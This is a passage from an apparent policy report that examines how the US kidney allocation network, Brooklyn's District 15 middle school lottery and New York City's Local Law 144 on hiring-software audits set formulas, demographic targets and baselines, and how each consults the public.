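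The formula doesn't reserve a share of kidneys for any racial or age group. But before making a major change to the formula, the network normally forecasts how many transplants each group would get, publishes the forecast and invites public comment. None of the companies or charities in the earlier cases did that.

### How the network changes the formula

According to Temple (2025), in *Update on the Continuous Distribution of Kidneys, Winter 2025*, federal regulations require the formula to rest on sound medical judgment, make the best use of organs, avoid wasting them and promote patients' access to transplants. It can factor in where a patient lives only as far as those aims require.

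A change usually starts in the network's kidney committee, whose members include professionals and patients. One member, Precious McCowan, is a kidney recipient and the mother of a donor, according to *Waiting time adjustment approved for kidney transplant candidates affected by race-based calculation* from UNOS, the nonprofit that long ran the network. A separate contractor, the Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients, simulates the proposal by applying the new formula to records of real patients and donors. The committee then publishes the proposal for about two months of public comment, revises it and sends it to the network's board for a vote. The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), a federal agency, oversees the process.

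The current formula uses "longevity matching", which gives the kidneys likely to last longest to the patients likely to live longest, but only for the best fifth of kidneys. The committee considered extending it to all kidneys. Temple reports that in simulations this lowered transplant rates for patients aged 35 to 50 and raised the failure rate of kidneys given to older people. Public comments were mixed, and some commenters pointed out weaknesses in the scores used for matching. The committee kept the narrower rule and published its reasons, so outsiders can see the alternative it rejected, the forecast effects and the argument against it.

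### Ten years of argument before the 2014 system

David Robinson's book *Voices in the Code* (2022) describes how the network developed its current kidney allocation system between 2004 and 2014. According to the book's publisher, the Russell Sage Foundation, Robinson drew on interviews and unpublished archives and found that participants gradually came to share a view of what was possible and what would be fair.

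The old system relied heavily on waiting time. Hospitals discarded kidneys that could have helped someone, and a patient's chances of getting a transplant varied with blood type and location. Some kidneys that might have worked for decades went to people who were unlikely to live that long. Some younger patients had to rejoin the list because the kidneys they received soon failed.

The committee first proposed ranking patients by how many extra years of life a transplant would give them. It dropped the idea after critics objected that it was hard to understand and favored the young. In 2011 it suggested matching the best 20 percent of kidneys to the patients with the longest expected survival and, for the other 80 percent, giving priority to patients within 15 years of the donor's age. Federal officials advised that the age-matching rule would conflict with the Age Discrimination Act of 1975,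 so the committee dropped that rule.

The board approved the final version in 2013, and it took effect in December 2014. It kept the matching for the best fifth of kidneys, so age still counts for those, but only as one part of a survival score that also includes diabetes, time on dialysis and earlier transplants. It also counted waiting time from the start of dialysis, even if a patient joined the list years later. That helped people whose doctors had been slow to refer them.

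In 2014 Israni and colleagues published a simulation of the new rule. It forecast that the median transplanted kidney would last 9.07 years instead of 8.82. People aged 18 to 49 would get more of the transplants and people over 50 fewer, with little change by race. In 2017 Melanson and colleagues reported in Health Affairs that the gap in transplant rates between Black and White patients had narrowed after the change, more than the simulation had forecast. A forecast like this can help identify who might lose from a proposal, but someone still has to check what happens after the rule changes.

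Stanford HAI's *Evolution of an Algorithm* (2020), an article on Robinson's research, calls public input and transparency key to the overhaul. Both clearly shaped it, but federal civil rights law, rather than a public comment, ruled out matching by age.

### The race adjustment

The 2014 system kept a calculation that delayed some Black patients' transplants. A patient who is not yet on dialysis can start building up waiting time only when eGFR, an estimate of kidney function, falls to 20 or below. Laboratories calculate eGFR from a blood test, age and sex, and for years they also adjusted it for race. The adjustment made a Black patient's kidneys appear healthier than those of a non-Black patient with the same test result, age and sex (SRTR 2024).

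One widely used formula multiplied a Black patient's result by 1.159. An unadjusted estimate of 18 therefore became an official estimate of 20.9, just too high to qualify. The unadjusted estimate had to fall to about 17.3 before waiting time began. For a patient whose unadjusted estimate was falling by two points a year, the adjustment delayed the start of waiting time by about 16 months.

The board voted to ban race-based estimates in June 2022, and the ban took effect that July. It helped future patients but did not restore the waiting time that others had already lost. In December the board unanimously approved a correction, which took effect on January 5, 2023, according to OPTN's *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate*. Hospitals had 365 days to review their lists, identify every Black patient who would have qualified earlier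 without the race adjustment, and apply to have those patients' starting dates moved earlier.

The American Kidney Fund reports that more than 21,000 people gained waiting time, averaging just over a year and a half each, and that the correction was associated with about five more transplants per 1,000 listings among Black patients. A study of the policy by Khazanchi and colleagues, published in JAMA Internal Medicine in March 2026, also found an association with higher transplant rates among Black patients. HealthDay (2026) describes the study as quasi-experimental, meaning that the researchers did not assign patients to groups at random.

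Discussing the study with ConsultantLive, Garimella stressed that transplants for other groups did not fall. Moving people up a list doesn't create kidneys, so the loss to other patients was probably either too thinly spread to detect or hidden by growth in the total number of transplants. Garimella also said that getting onto the list remains the harder problem. Used as a baseline, the waiting list therefore has the same weakness as LinkedIn's retrieved pool.

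### Why an open process missed it

The eGFR adjustment was easy to miss because it was not in the allocation formula, which did not mention race. The network's rule contained the threshold of 20, and laboratories decided how to calculate each patient's eGFR. The simulations were also unlikely to reveal the problem because they used patients' existing waiting times. They could compare how Black and White patients fared under two formulas, but could not show that some Black patients' waiting times had started late.

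This can't be the whole explanation, because the published rule contained another race term. The network scores the quality of each donated kidney, and until 2024 it rated kidneys from Black donors as worse. The American Kidney Fund says this could raise a kidney's score by up to 20 percent, with a higher score meaning lower quality. Doctors had long accepted both uses of race as ways to make medical predictions more accurate, so the professionals who dominate the process had little reason to question them. Pressure to change eGFR came from outside the network. In 2021 a task force of two national kidney organizations recommended a formula without race, and the network's ban followed nine months later.

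Publishing a rule lets critics examine it, but they also need to know how its inputs are produced, and someone has to question the experts' assumptions. The network now checks more directly for this kind of harm. OPTN (2024) lists the measures the network has tracked for Black patients since the ban, including how many join the waiting list before starting dialysis, how long they wait and how many die waiting.

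### Asking people to weigh the goals

The current system sorts patients into classes, and everyone in a higher class comes before everyone in a lower one. A patient just inside a distance limit can therefore outrank a sicker one just outside it. In a project called continuous distribution, the network set out to replace the classes with a single score that adds up points for each factor, which required someone to decide how many points each factor was worth.

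From January 27 to March 23, 2022, anyone could take part in an online exercise to help set the weights. Participants compared eight kinds of patient, two at a time, such as a child and someone who had waited 10 to 15 years, and rated how much more one mattered than the other, from 1 (equal) to 9 (extremely important). The method, called the analytic hierarchy process, turns these ratings into weights. If someone rates urgency twice as important as waiting time and four times as important as nearness, and waiting time twice as important as nearness, then urgency, waiting time and nearness get weights in the ratio 4:2:1, or about 57, 29 and 14 percent.

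The Pittsburgh food charity's software ran a new vote for every donation, whereas the kidney exercise was meant to inform one fixed formula, which is easier for patients to read and outsiders to check.

The network presented the exercise at 11 regional meetings and ten committee meetings and held a webinar for patients. Of the 431 people who took part, 65 percent worked at transplant hospitals, 10 percent (about 43) were patients or their relatives, and 1 percent (about four) came from the general public or gave another answer (Larkin, 2022, *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys*). Some of the professionals had also had transplants. Larkin warns that this was not a public opinion survey and that the overall result leans toward the views of hospital staff. The network therefore also published a version of the results that gave six groups of participants equal weight.

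Medical urgency, meaning that a patient can no longer get dialysis, won all seven of its comparisons, and nearness to the donor hospital lost all seven. Participants split over whether a child or a former organ donor should come first. Their comments, which the network published, explain some of the disagreement. Several people thought that giving former donors less than top priority would break a promise to them. One participant opposed any priority for urgency because it was "very prone to gaming".

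### From the exercise to the weights

The network's staff combined these results with those of the kidney committee, which had done the same exercise. In April 2022 they presented draft weights to a working group of the kidney and pancreas committees. The minutes (OPTN, 2022) record how the group adjusted these weights before the first simulations. The table compares the draft and adjusted weights with the four versions that Temple published in 2025.

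| Factor | First draft, 2022 | Changes suggested at the meeting | Versions published in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical urgency | 15% | 15% | 9.6% |
| Under 18 | 15% | 15% | 10.0% |
| Former living donor | 15% | 15% | 9.6% |
| Antibodies that make a match hard to find | 10% | 15% | 40.0% |
| Waiting time | 10% | 10% | 3.9–5.1% |
| Blood type | 10% | 5% | 9.3% |
| Nearness to the donor hospital | 5% | 10% | 5.9–7.9% |
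| Tissue match | 5% | 5% | 1.0–3.0% |
| Longevity match | 5% | 5% | 4.2–6.4% |
| Earlier transplant of certain other organs | 5% | 5% | 3.2% |

(The first draft adds up to only 95 percent.)

The working group doubled the weight for nearness to bring it into line with the kidney committee's answers, although participants in the public exercise had ranked nearness last. One chair suggested the change to antibodies for a further simulation.

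The committee changed its method for choosing weights after simulations showed that the hardest-to-match patients would lose access under every version it had tried. It worked with researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who built a faster simulator. *Modernizing the Design Process for US Organ Allocation Policy* reports that the simulator cut the time to simulate a year of allocation from more than six hours to about 15 seconds, and presents results from 50,000 simulated policies. The committee could now specify the outcomes it wanted and have software search for weights that would produce them.

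One of those outcomes was the smallest possible gap in transplant rates between racial groups. This is the closest the network has come to a representation target, and its baseline is the waiting list. The score does not use race, whereas LinkedIn's re-ranking uses each candidate's inferred gender. The software tries different weights for medical and practical factors, and the simulation estimates the racial gap each set of weights would produce.

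The weights are hard to interpret without the scales behind them. The 40 percent weight for antibodies affects few people, because almost all of those points go to patients who are incompatible with more than 99.9 percent of donors. Waiting time earns its full weight after ten years and keeps adding points at the same rate, so the other factors can be measured in years of waiting. Being under 18 was worth 15 years of waiting under the weights suggested in 2022, and is worth 20 to 26 years in the later versions. Being within 50 nautical miles of the donor hospital instead of 500 went from 7.5 years to between 9 and 15.

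People who took part in the exercise might be surprised by that last figure. The committee had good reasons to look at outcomes, since nobody can tell from comparing two imaginary patients how a weight will affect a list of real ones. But the public helped choose only the starting point, and the committee chose the outcomes that replaced it. The 2025 update published the new weights in an appendix, but its questions for the public were about efficiency and hard-to-place kidneys.

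### Where the reform stands in 2026

In September 2025 the kidney committee's chair said that all continuous distribution projects were on hold, according to OPTN (2025) minutes. The network first had to deal with kidneys going to patients out of order. The organizations that recover organs sometimes skip down the list, usually on the grounds that a kidney is hard to place and will otherwise go to waste. *Is Expedited Kidney Donation More Effective Than In-Sequence?* (Yu, 2026) reports that 4,595 kidneys went to patients out of order in 2024, or 22.6 percent of transplants from deceased donors. The median place on the list where skipping began had moved from 393rd to 28th, which suggests that organizations often gave up on the list before they knew a kidney was hard to place.

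So for more than a fifth of these transplants, the published formula did not fully determine who got the kidney. An auditor who checked only the formula would miss this. It came to light because the network records every offer. In January 2026, the proposals to fix the problem were still concepts and faced a federal review before any public comment, according to OPTN (2026) minutes.

The network can also change a ranking rule before public comment. Lungs already had a continuous score, and HRSA found that out-of-order offers had increased after the score was introduced. In November 2025 the board raised the weight for placing lungs efficiently, which mostly means nearby, from 10 to 15 percent and reduced the other weights in proportion. It used an emergency procedure, in response to a HRSA directive (OPTN, 2026, February minutes). The bylaws required public comment within six months of the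 vote, but not before the change took effect.

Many of the comments on HRSA's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* are hostile. Several, from July 2026, say that the network's lung committee unanimously opposed the change, and some warn that more of the sickest patients could die waiting. The Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) argued that the problem of out-of-order lung offers had largely resolved itself, and asked how the board had used the experts' advice. LifeLink of Georgia, which recovers organs, accepted that the board has the final say but wanted it to explain why it did not follow the committee's recommendation.

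A 2023 law let HRSA split the work of running the network, which UNOS had done alone since 1986, among several organizations. HRSA is now working with a research organization to reform the network's governing body, in response to what American Institutes for Research's *Enhancing Accountability and Performance of the Organ Transplant System* calls "eroding public trust".

### What a search company could copy

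The forecasts would be the easiest part for LinkedIn to copy. It could rerun a month of past searches with several different baselines, then publish women's share of the first page under each. It could also test a change on real users, as it did in 2018, which the network cannot easily do with patients. When the network can't simulate a change, it can still announce in advance what it will measure, as OPTN minutes describe for a new rule on patients who need several organs at once.

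Those minutes also show how little work it takes to record why an idea was rejected. One member wanted to reserve one of each donor's two kidneys for patients who need only a kidney. Another called it arbitrary to divide kidneys donor by donor, and the chair of the committee proposing the rule replied that at least one kidney was usually left over anyway. Readers can see that answer even if they disagree with it. LinkedIn could likewise explain why it chose the retrieved pool over the workforce as its benchmark.

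Publishing the whole formula would be harder for a search company, because people could rewrite their profiles or pages to rank higher. Kidney patients and their hospitals can also influence their rankings to some extent, but most of the inputs are medical facts that the network can check. A search company could avoid most of the risk by publishing its target, baseline and tolerance while keeping its relevance model private.

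Other parts of the kidney process depend on conditions that search companies lack. Everyone involved in kidney allocation agrees on its purpose, set out in regulations, of using scarce organs well and fairly. A recruiter search has to serve the employers who pay for it as well as the people it ranks. The transplant network also has far better data. Hospitals report each patient's race and what happens after a transplant, whereas LinkedIn lacks race data for most of its American members and did not count hires in its published tests.

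Finally, the network has a legal duty to consult. It delayed consultation on the lung decision, but it still had to ask for comments, and HRSA published the criticism on its website. LinkedIn and Pinterest had no such duty when they chose their targets, and could change them without telling the people they rank.

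## School admissions in Brooklyn, where residents helped set a demographic target

The kidney network asks the public about its formula, which has no demographic target. Residents of Community School District 15 in Brooklyn, New York, helped write a middle school admissions rule that has one. The rule first applied to students entering in fall 2019. At every school, 52 percent of the seats go first to students who are from low-income families, are learning English or live in temporary housing.

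School admissions resemble a recruiter's search in that a popular school has more applicants than seats, so someone has to decide who comes first.

### How the lottery works

District 15 includes wealthy neighborhoods such as Park Slope and poorer ones such as Sunset Park and Red Hook. In 2018 it had 11 middle schools with about 6,000 students, and families could apply to any of them. Ten of the schools chose among applicants using "screens", such as grades, test scores, attendance and auditions. WXY Studio's *D15 Diversity Plan* (2018), which proposed the lottery, reports that 20 percent of students at the Math & Science Exploratory School qualified for free or reduced-price lunch, compared with 96 and 97 percent at two schools in Sunset Park.

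The plan abolished the screens but still let families rank the schools. A school with more applicants than seats now fills its seats in two draws. Only students with priority enter the first draw, for 52 percent of the seats. Those who don't get a seat join everyone else in a second draw for the remaining 48 percent. If a school has too few priority applicants to fill the first 52 percent, the leftover seats go into the second draw.

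Suppose 200 students apply for 100 seats, and 104 of them have priority. The first draw gives seats to 52 students with priority. The other 52 then compete with the 96 students without priority for the remaining 48 seats, and get about 17 of those seats. Students with priority are 52 percent of the applicants but get about 69 percent of the seats. The rule therefore sets a minimum share for students with priority but no maximum, whereas LinkedIn's algorithm sets both for each group.

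### Where the 52 percent came from

In the 2017–18 school year, 52 percent of the district's middle-school students qualified for free or reduced-price lunch. The plan set the admissions priority at every school to that share and recommended updating it each year. It also set a looser enrollment goal, that low-income students should make up 40 to 75 percent of every school by the fourth year. The upper limit is further from the district average than the lower limit so that the burden of integration would not fall mainly on students in Sunset Park.

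The baseline counts only low-income students, but students who are learning English or live in temporary housing also get priority. By a later city measure, the full priority group was 56 percent of students in 2018–19.

Much of the case against screens was about race. WXY Studio calculated that a rule allowing fewer than five late arrivals would exclude 44 percent of Black applicants and 36 percent of Latino applicants, but only 16 percent of White ones. But the lottery does not use race. The Supreme Court restricted the explicit use of race in school choice in 2007, and *The Price of Quota-based Diversity in Assignment Problems* (2017) reports that districts have commonly used socioeconomic status instead. When the city approved the Brooklyn plan, the education news site Chalkbeat pointed out that class is often tied to race, so the priority could also integrate the schools racially.

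An income-based rule may reduce racial segregation less effectively than a racial rule. Wake County, North Carolina, assigned students to schools partly by race, then switched to income. McMillian, Fuller and colleagues (2015) found modestly more racial segregation under the income-based plan, though the county remained desegregated compared with other large districts in the state.

### Who wrote the plan

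Parents had campaigned against the admissions screens for years. In 2017 the city's education department paid the planning firm WXY Studio $150,000 to run a consultation, according to City Limits. The department and the firm, with local advice, chose a 16-member working group that included parents, students, teachers, principals, local organizations and department staff. A recommendation needed 12 votes, and members who disagreed could have their objections printed in the report.

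The organizers sought people from different neighborhoods and backgrounds, including two who spoke only Spanish. They also looked for experience with diversity work, which probably favored supporters of change. One member came from D15 Parents for Middle School Equity, whose *We Know it When We See It* recounts the campaign to end screening. Another was the principal of M.S. 51, one of the most sought-after screened schools.

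Three public workshops between February and May 2018 drew 240, 175 and 120 people, and 150 attended the final presentation in June. All four events had Spanish and Mandarin interpreters. The organizers also held meetings in Spanish and Mandarin, met public-housing residents, made more than 100 phone calls and worked with a local parish to reach people who might not attend the events. They still concluded that Latino, Asian American and public-housing residents were underrepresented at the large events and in the survey.

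The survey's 879 replies did not reflect the district's population. Park Slope has 16 percent of residents but supplied 37 percent of the replies, while Sunset Park has 41 percent of residents and supplied 18 percent. Overall, 78 percent of respondents supported priority for disadvantaged students, but 58 percent also thought screens were appropriate. Support for screens was 62 percent in Park Slope and 42 percent in Sunset Park. Weighting the replies by neighborhood population would reduce overall support for screens only to about 53 percent.

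The working group recommended abolishing all the screens anyway. It had never meant the survey to be a vote, and people at the third workshop had strongly supported removing the screens. The survey also closed only two days before the final presentation. The consultation is therefore better evidence of support for the priority than for ending screening.

The city made the final decision. The mayor and the schools chancellor approved the plan in September 2018, according to testimony by the NYC Comptroller. The education department accepted 60 of the 64 recommendations.

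### What changed in the schools

Chalkbeat (2022) reported that in the first year, economic segregation among sixth graders fell by 55 percent and racial segregation by 38 percent. The most detailed later figures come from WXY Studio's *District 15 Diversity Plan Evaluation & Reflection* (2024). A state grant paid for this commissioned audit, in which the firm evaluated a plan it had helped produce. The table shows the audit's figures for five schools and the district.

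| School | With priority status, 2018–19 | With priority status, 2022–23 | White, 2018–19 | White, 2022–23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M.S. 51 | 33% | 60% | 49% | 28% |
| Math & Science Exploratory | 28% | 47% | 53% | 43% |
| New Voices | 30% | 46% | 53% | 44% |
| M.S. 88 | 81% | 65% | 10% | 20% |
| Brooklyn Collaborative | 60% | 42% | 26% | 45% |
| District | 56% | 59% | 31% | 30% |

Most of these schools moved toward the district's mix, but Brooklyn Collaborative went past it. Across the district, the number of schools where 40 to 70 percent of students had priority status rose from three of 11 to ten of 12. The exceptions were the same two Sunset Park schools, still at 91 and 92 percent. The upper limit had dropped from 75 to 70 percent by then, but no school was in between.

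A school can be within this range without reaching 52 percent, and in 2022–23 eight of the 12 schools were below that figure. Every school had enough priority applicants to fill its priority seats, according to WXY Studio, but an applicant may get a place at another school they ranked higher.

The district's middle schools went from second most segregated among the city's 32 districts to 19th, on an index of how unevenly students with priority status are spread across schools. Its elementary schools, which mostly serve their own neighborhoods, remained the most segregated in the city. This suggests that the admissions rule made the middle schools less segregated, because a change in who lived in the district should have affected the elementary schools too.

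*Integrating New York City Schools* (Idoux, 2022) provides more independent evidence. It compared changes in District 15 and a Manhattan district that had also reformed admissions with changes elsewhere, and found that both reforms reduced segregation. Citing the study, the NYC Comptroller reports that economic segregation in District 15 fell 27 percent and racial segregation fell 14 percent between 2015 and 2021. These declines are smaller than the first-year figures, probably in part because the first-year figures covered only the first grade admitted by lottery. In both sets of figures, racial segregation fell less than economic segregation.

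### Whether families left

Some families left the public schools. Gothamist's *Some Brooklyn Parents Pull Kids Into Private School* (May 2019) described parents who were unhappy with their assigned schools after the first lottery. Idoux found that the two reforms increased the number of White and high-income students who left.

WXY Studio's figures look more reassuring. Middle-school enrollment fell 11 percent in the district between 2018–19 and 2022–23, compared with 14 percent citywide. Enrollment in charter schools, which are publicly funded but run independently, fell 1 percent in the district but grew 29 percent citywide.

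But the district had been growing before the plan. In the four years up to 2018–19, its annual enrollment growth averaged nearly five percentage points more than the city's. Over the next four years, the difference averaged about one point. The pandemic makes it hard to tell how much of that slowdown the plan caused, but the comparison with the city does not contradict Idoux's finding.

When families leave the district's public schools, the baseline also changes, because it counts only students enrolled there. If richer families leave, the low-income share rises, and every school can match the new average even though fewer rich and poor children attend school together. The district's White share fell only from 31 to 30 percent, which suggests that this had not happened on a large scale by 2022–23.

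### The objections and the replies

Parents who wanted to keep the screens said the screens rewarded merit. At a session for Mandarin speakers during the 2024 evaluation, one parent complained that hardworking children were "left in the hands of the lottery". Supporters of the plan could reply that lateness depends partly on a child's family, and that elementary schools may not grade consistently. Neither reply fully addresses standardized test scores. A screen requiring a passing score in math or English would have excluded 17 percent of Asian applicants, the lowest share of any major racial group, so some Asian families may have had more to lose from ending it.

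Test results since then show no large academic loss. The district's students scored 8 percent higher in math than similar students elsewhere in the city in 2018–19, and 7 percent higher in 2022–23. For students with priority status, the lead grew from 4 to 7 percent. However, the evaluators did not match students on earlier scores, so these comparisons cannot isolate the plan's effect.

Another worry was that students of color would have to do most of the traveling. The working group responded by keeping school choice, and the average distance to school barely changed. But many Sunset Park parents still thought traveling to other neighborhoods was unsafe, and parent-led research projects found that families wanted good middle schools close to home. The city opened one in Red Hook in 2022 and planned another in Sunset Park for 2024. However, schools close to home could make it harder to mix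 students from different neighborhoods.

Principals objected that integration could cost their schools money. In Brooklyn, a school gets federal Title I funding only if at least 60 percent of its students are low-income. The district's average is just below that, so a school that matches it loses the funding. Brooklyn Collaborative lost its funding this way, and an administrator put the loss at $400,000. The 2018 plan included a request to protect schools from such losses, but the district could not change the federal law.

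One principal asked why students with disabilities had no priority. They made up about a quarter of the district's middle-school students when the working group chose its categories.

### Why the public could check the number

The 52 percent target was easier to defend in public than a target chosen inside a company. The pool consisted of the students already in the district's middle schools, and anyone could look up how many of them qualified for subsidized lunch. A parent who disagreed with the target could point to another figure from the same records. LinkedIn's pool, by contrast, changes with every search, and only LinkedIn can see all of it.

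The city also publishes each school's demographics every year. It released the first lottery offers in April 2019 (Brooklyn Eagle, *Two NYC districts embarked on middle school integration plans*, 2019) and preliminary enrollment figures that November. Outsiders can use public data to apply a different standard. NYU Steinhardt, for example, calls a school racially representative if its shares of Asian, Black, Latino and White students are each within ten percentage points of their shares among K–8 students living in the district. M.S. 51 would probably have failed that test in 2022–23, when 24 percent of its students were Asian, compared with 11 percent of the district's middle-school students.

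The follow-up fell short of the plan. The working group wanted a public review every year, but the first comprehensive evaluation took five years to appear. The city had not updated the 52 percent figure either, although 59 percent of students had priority status by 2022–23. In the evaluation's survey, 44 percent of respondents who said they qualified for priority were not at all familiar with the plan, compared with 36 percent of all respondents.

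### The debate in 2026

New York has not decided whether to do something similar citywide. In September 2026, Mayor Zohran Mamdani promised a plan on school segregation after criticism from the journalist Nikole Hannah-Jones, who feared that momentum for integration had "gone completely dormant". He did not commit to specific policies (Zimmerman, 2026, *Nikole Hannah-Jones challenged Mamdani on school segregation. Here's his response*). In late November, *The achievement gaps in NYC's public schools, stat by stat* (Hong, 2026) reported growing pressure on the mayor to act. The city's current round of middle-school applications closes on December 11.

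## New York City's hiring law, which requires audits but sets no target

New York City's law on hiring software, Local Law 144, sets no target, unlike the Brooklyn school lottery, whose target is public. An employer that uses such software must have it audited every year for differences by sex and race and must publish the results, but can keep using it whatever the results are. The city council passed the law in November 2021, and the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), a city agency, began enforcing it on July 5, 2023. No government had previously required bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024).

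### What the law covers and requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers software that uses statistics or machine learning to score, classify, recommend or rank people who have applied for a job or are up for promotion. It applies only if the software is used to "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. Under the rules of the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), that means the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The law applies to jobs based at least part of the time in a city office, and to remote jobs associated with one.

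Each audit is valid for one year. The employer must post a summary of it on its website, including the source of the data and the results for each group. At least ten business days before using the software, the employer must also tell applicants who live in the city that it will be used and what it assesses. A general notice on the employer's careers page is enough. The notice has to explain how to ask for another selection process, but the employer doesn't have to provide one. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation, and each day of unlawful use is a separate violation.

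The law requires an "independent" auditor, meaning one who has not helped build or use the tool and who has no job with, or financial stake in, the employer or vendor. But the employer or vendor still commissions the audit, choosing and paying the auditor.

### Selection rates, scoring rates and impact ratios

A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who move forward. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If 200 men and 200 women apply and the software selects 40 men and 30 women, the selection rates are 20 and 15 percent, so the women's impact ratio is 15 ÷ 20 = 0.75.

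This measure uses the applicant pool as its built-in baseline, since if every group's ratio is 1, each group has the same share of those selected as of those who applied. In the example, women are 50 percent of applicants and 43 percent of those selected, a skew of −0.15. Like LinkedIn's retrieved pool, this baseline leaves out anyone who was put off earlier, in this case by the job advertisement.

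The ratio also depends on how selective the tool is. A gap of five percentage points gives 0.75 when the rates are 20 and 15 percent, but 0.94 when they are 85 and 80 percent.

When a tool scores applicants without selecting anyone, the auditor finds the median score of the whole sample and calculates each group's scoring rate, which is the share of the group that scored above that median. In an example from DCWP's rules, a tool scores "culture fit". About 54 percent of the men and 45 percent of the women score above the median, so the women's impact ratio is 0.82.

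Every group is compared with the highest-scoring group, even if that group is tiny. When the same example combines sex with race, the top scoring rate is 75 percent, shared by groups of 16 Hispanic men and four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men. If the fourth Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander man had also scored above the median, his group's rate would have been 100 percent, and every other group's ratio would have fallen by about a quarter.

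### The four-fifths rule

The formula comes from federal guidelines on employee selection. Under their "four-fifths rule", an impact ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible disparate impact, and regulators may investigate. The rule is only a rough guide, because an employer may be able to justify a lower ratio and a higher one doesn't rule out discrimination.

The women's ratio of 0.75 falls below that line, but chance could explain it. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) counts a low ratio as adverse impact only if it is also statistically significant, with a z-score of at least 1.96. For selection rates of 20 and 15 percent, the z-score is about 1.3 with 200 applicants of each sex and about 4.2 with 2,000 of each.

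Local Law 144 uses the formula but sets no threshold. According to DCWP's guidance, the law requires no specific action on the results, though other laws against discrimination still apply. An employer with a ratio of 0.75 therefore complies by publishing it, but doing so may give evidence to someone who wants to sue. Wright and colleagues estimate that an employer could be fined at most $547,500 a year for ignoring the law, and point out that a discrimination case could cost much more. A lawyer might reasonably advise a client with bad results to keep them private and risk the fine.

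### How public comment changed the rules

The law left the details of the audit to DCWP, which published two drafts and held a hearing on each before issuing the final rules in April 2023. The second draft drew 175 pages of written comments and 40 minutes of testimony, according to JD Supra. The table compares the first draft with the final version.

| Subject | First draft, September 2022 | Final rules, April 2023 |
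|---|---|---|
| Comparing scores | Each group's average score | Share of each group above the overall median |
| Tools that affect a person's conclusions | Covered if they "overrule or modify" them | Covered only if they overrule them |
| Auditor | Had no part in using or developing the tool | Also has no job with, or financial interest in, the employer or vendor |
| Small groups | No exception | Auditor may leave out the ratio for a group under 2 percent of the data |
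| People of unknown sex or race | Not mentioned | Summary must give their number |

The change from averages to the median fixed a flaw. If men average 20 points and women 15, the ratio of averages is 0.75. Adding 80 points to everyone's score raises that ratio to 0.95, but it doesn't change anyone's rank or the share of each group that scores above the median.

*Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) analyzed the 46 comments on the second draft. Vendors wanted narrower definitions, more exceptions and more control over the audit. One hiring platform wanted to replace the outside auditor with an internal team, which auditing firms opposed. Civil society groups often asked DCWP to drop the words "substantially assist", because employers could use them to declare themselves exempt. Industry wanted to keep the words, and DCWP kept them.

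Some of the paper's authors had submitted comments, so they were not neutral observers. But the drafts support their main point, since the final definition covers fewer uses of a tool's output than the first, although DCWP did widen its definition of machine learning. Thirteen of the comments came from civil society organizations, but labor groups were poorly represented, and only a few comments discussed in detail what the rules would mean for job seekers. DCWP listed its changes without explaining why it accepted some requests and rejected others, whereas the kidney committee explained why it turned down wider longevity matching.

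### Looking for the audits

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search for the audits and notices of 391 employers. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, looking at its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages as a job seeker might. The team checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask about any missing audits or notices.

Researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about retail or warehouse jobs. It also included some employers that the researchers already knew had posted audits, so the share of all employers that had done so could be even lower.

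The figures do not show how many employers broke the law. A company with no audit on its website may use no hiring software, may have decided that its software is exempt, or may be hiding the results. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders cannot tell compliance from non-compliance. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

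The published audits are a poor guide to hiring software in general. The 18 reports included 13 different audits with 386 impact ratios, only nine of which were below 0.8. But auditors told Groves and colleagues that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule, and several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues also know of one employer that took down a report with ratios below 0.8. These accounts don't prove that employers hide bad results.

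### What auditors described

Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other experts between July 2023 and January 2024. Most approved of the law's aims but thought it worked badly. Clients asked whether an audit was worth the money. Vendors, who have no duties under the law but hold much of the data, were often reluctant to share it, and some auditors ran into non-disclosure agreements.

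One auditor said that someone acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". DCWP's guidance lets employers limit the data to a region or a period as long as the summary explains the limit. A reader may therefore learn that the sample was limited without learning what the full data would have shown.

The guidance bans demographic inference, so an auditor cannot use BISG or guess sex from first names. Auditors reported that it happens anyway. In one case, a client with no data on gender assumed that half its applicants were women because about half the population is. An audit of such data would be worthless even if the arithmetic were correct. But the ban also has a drawback, because applicants who don't state their sex or race are left out of the ratios.

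### The state's audit, and what the city has done since

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of DCWP's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. It called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP had found one problem among 32 companies. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found 17 possible violations that DCWP had missed, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

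*NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* reports that DCWP relied on complaints and received two in two years. Only three of the state auditors' 12 test calls reached the right place. Even if every call had, complaints would reveal few violations, because applicants can't complain about software they don't know about. The Comptroller's summary, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), says that DCWP had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI.

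DCWP agreed to adopt most of the state's 13 recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Several firms that advise employers predicted tougher enforcement in 2026, but they benefit when employers worry about compliance. In August 2026, DCWP's page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, still said that enforcement "will begin" in July 2023, and a legal overview by Cunningham and Witt (2026) still treated the state's audit as the law's main recent development. These sources are only weak evidence that little has changed, because DCWP may have increased inspections without announcing it.

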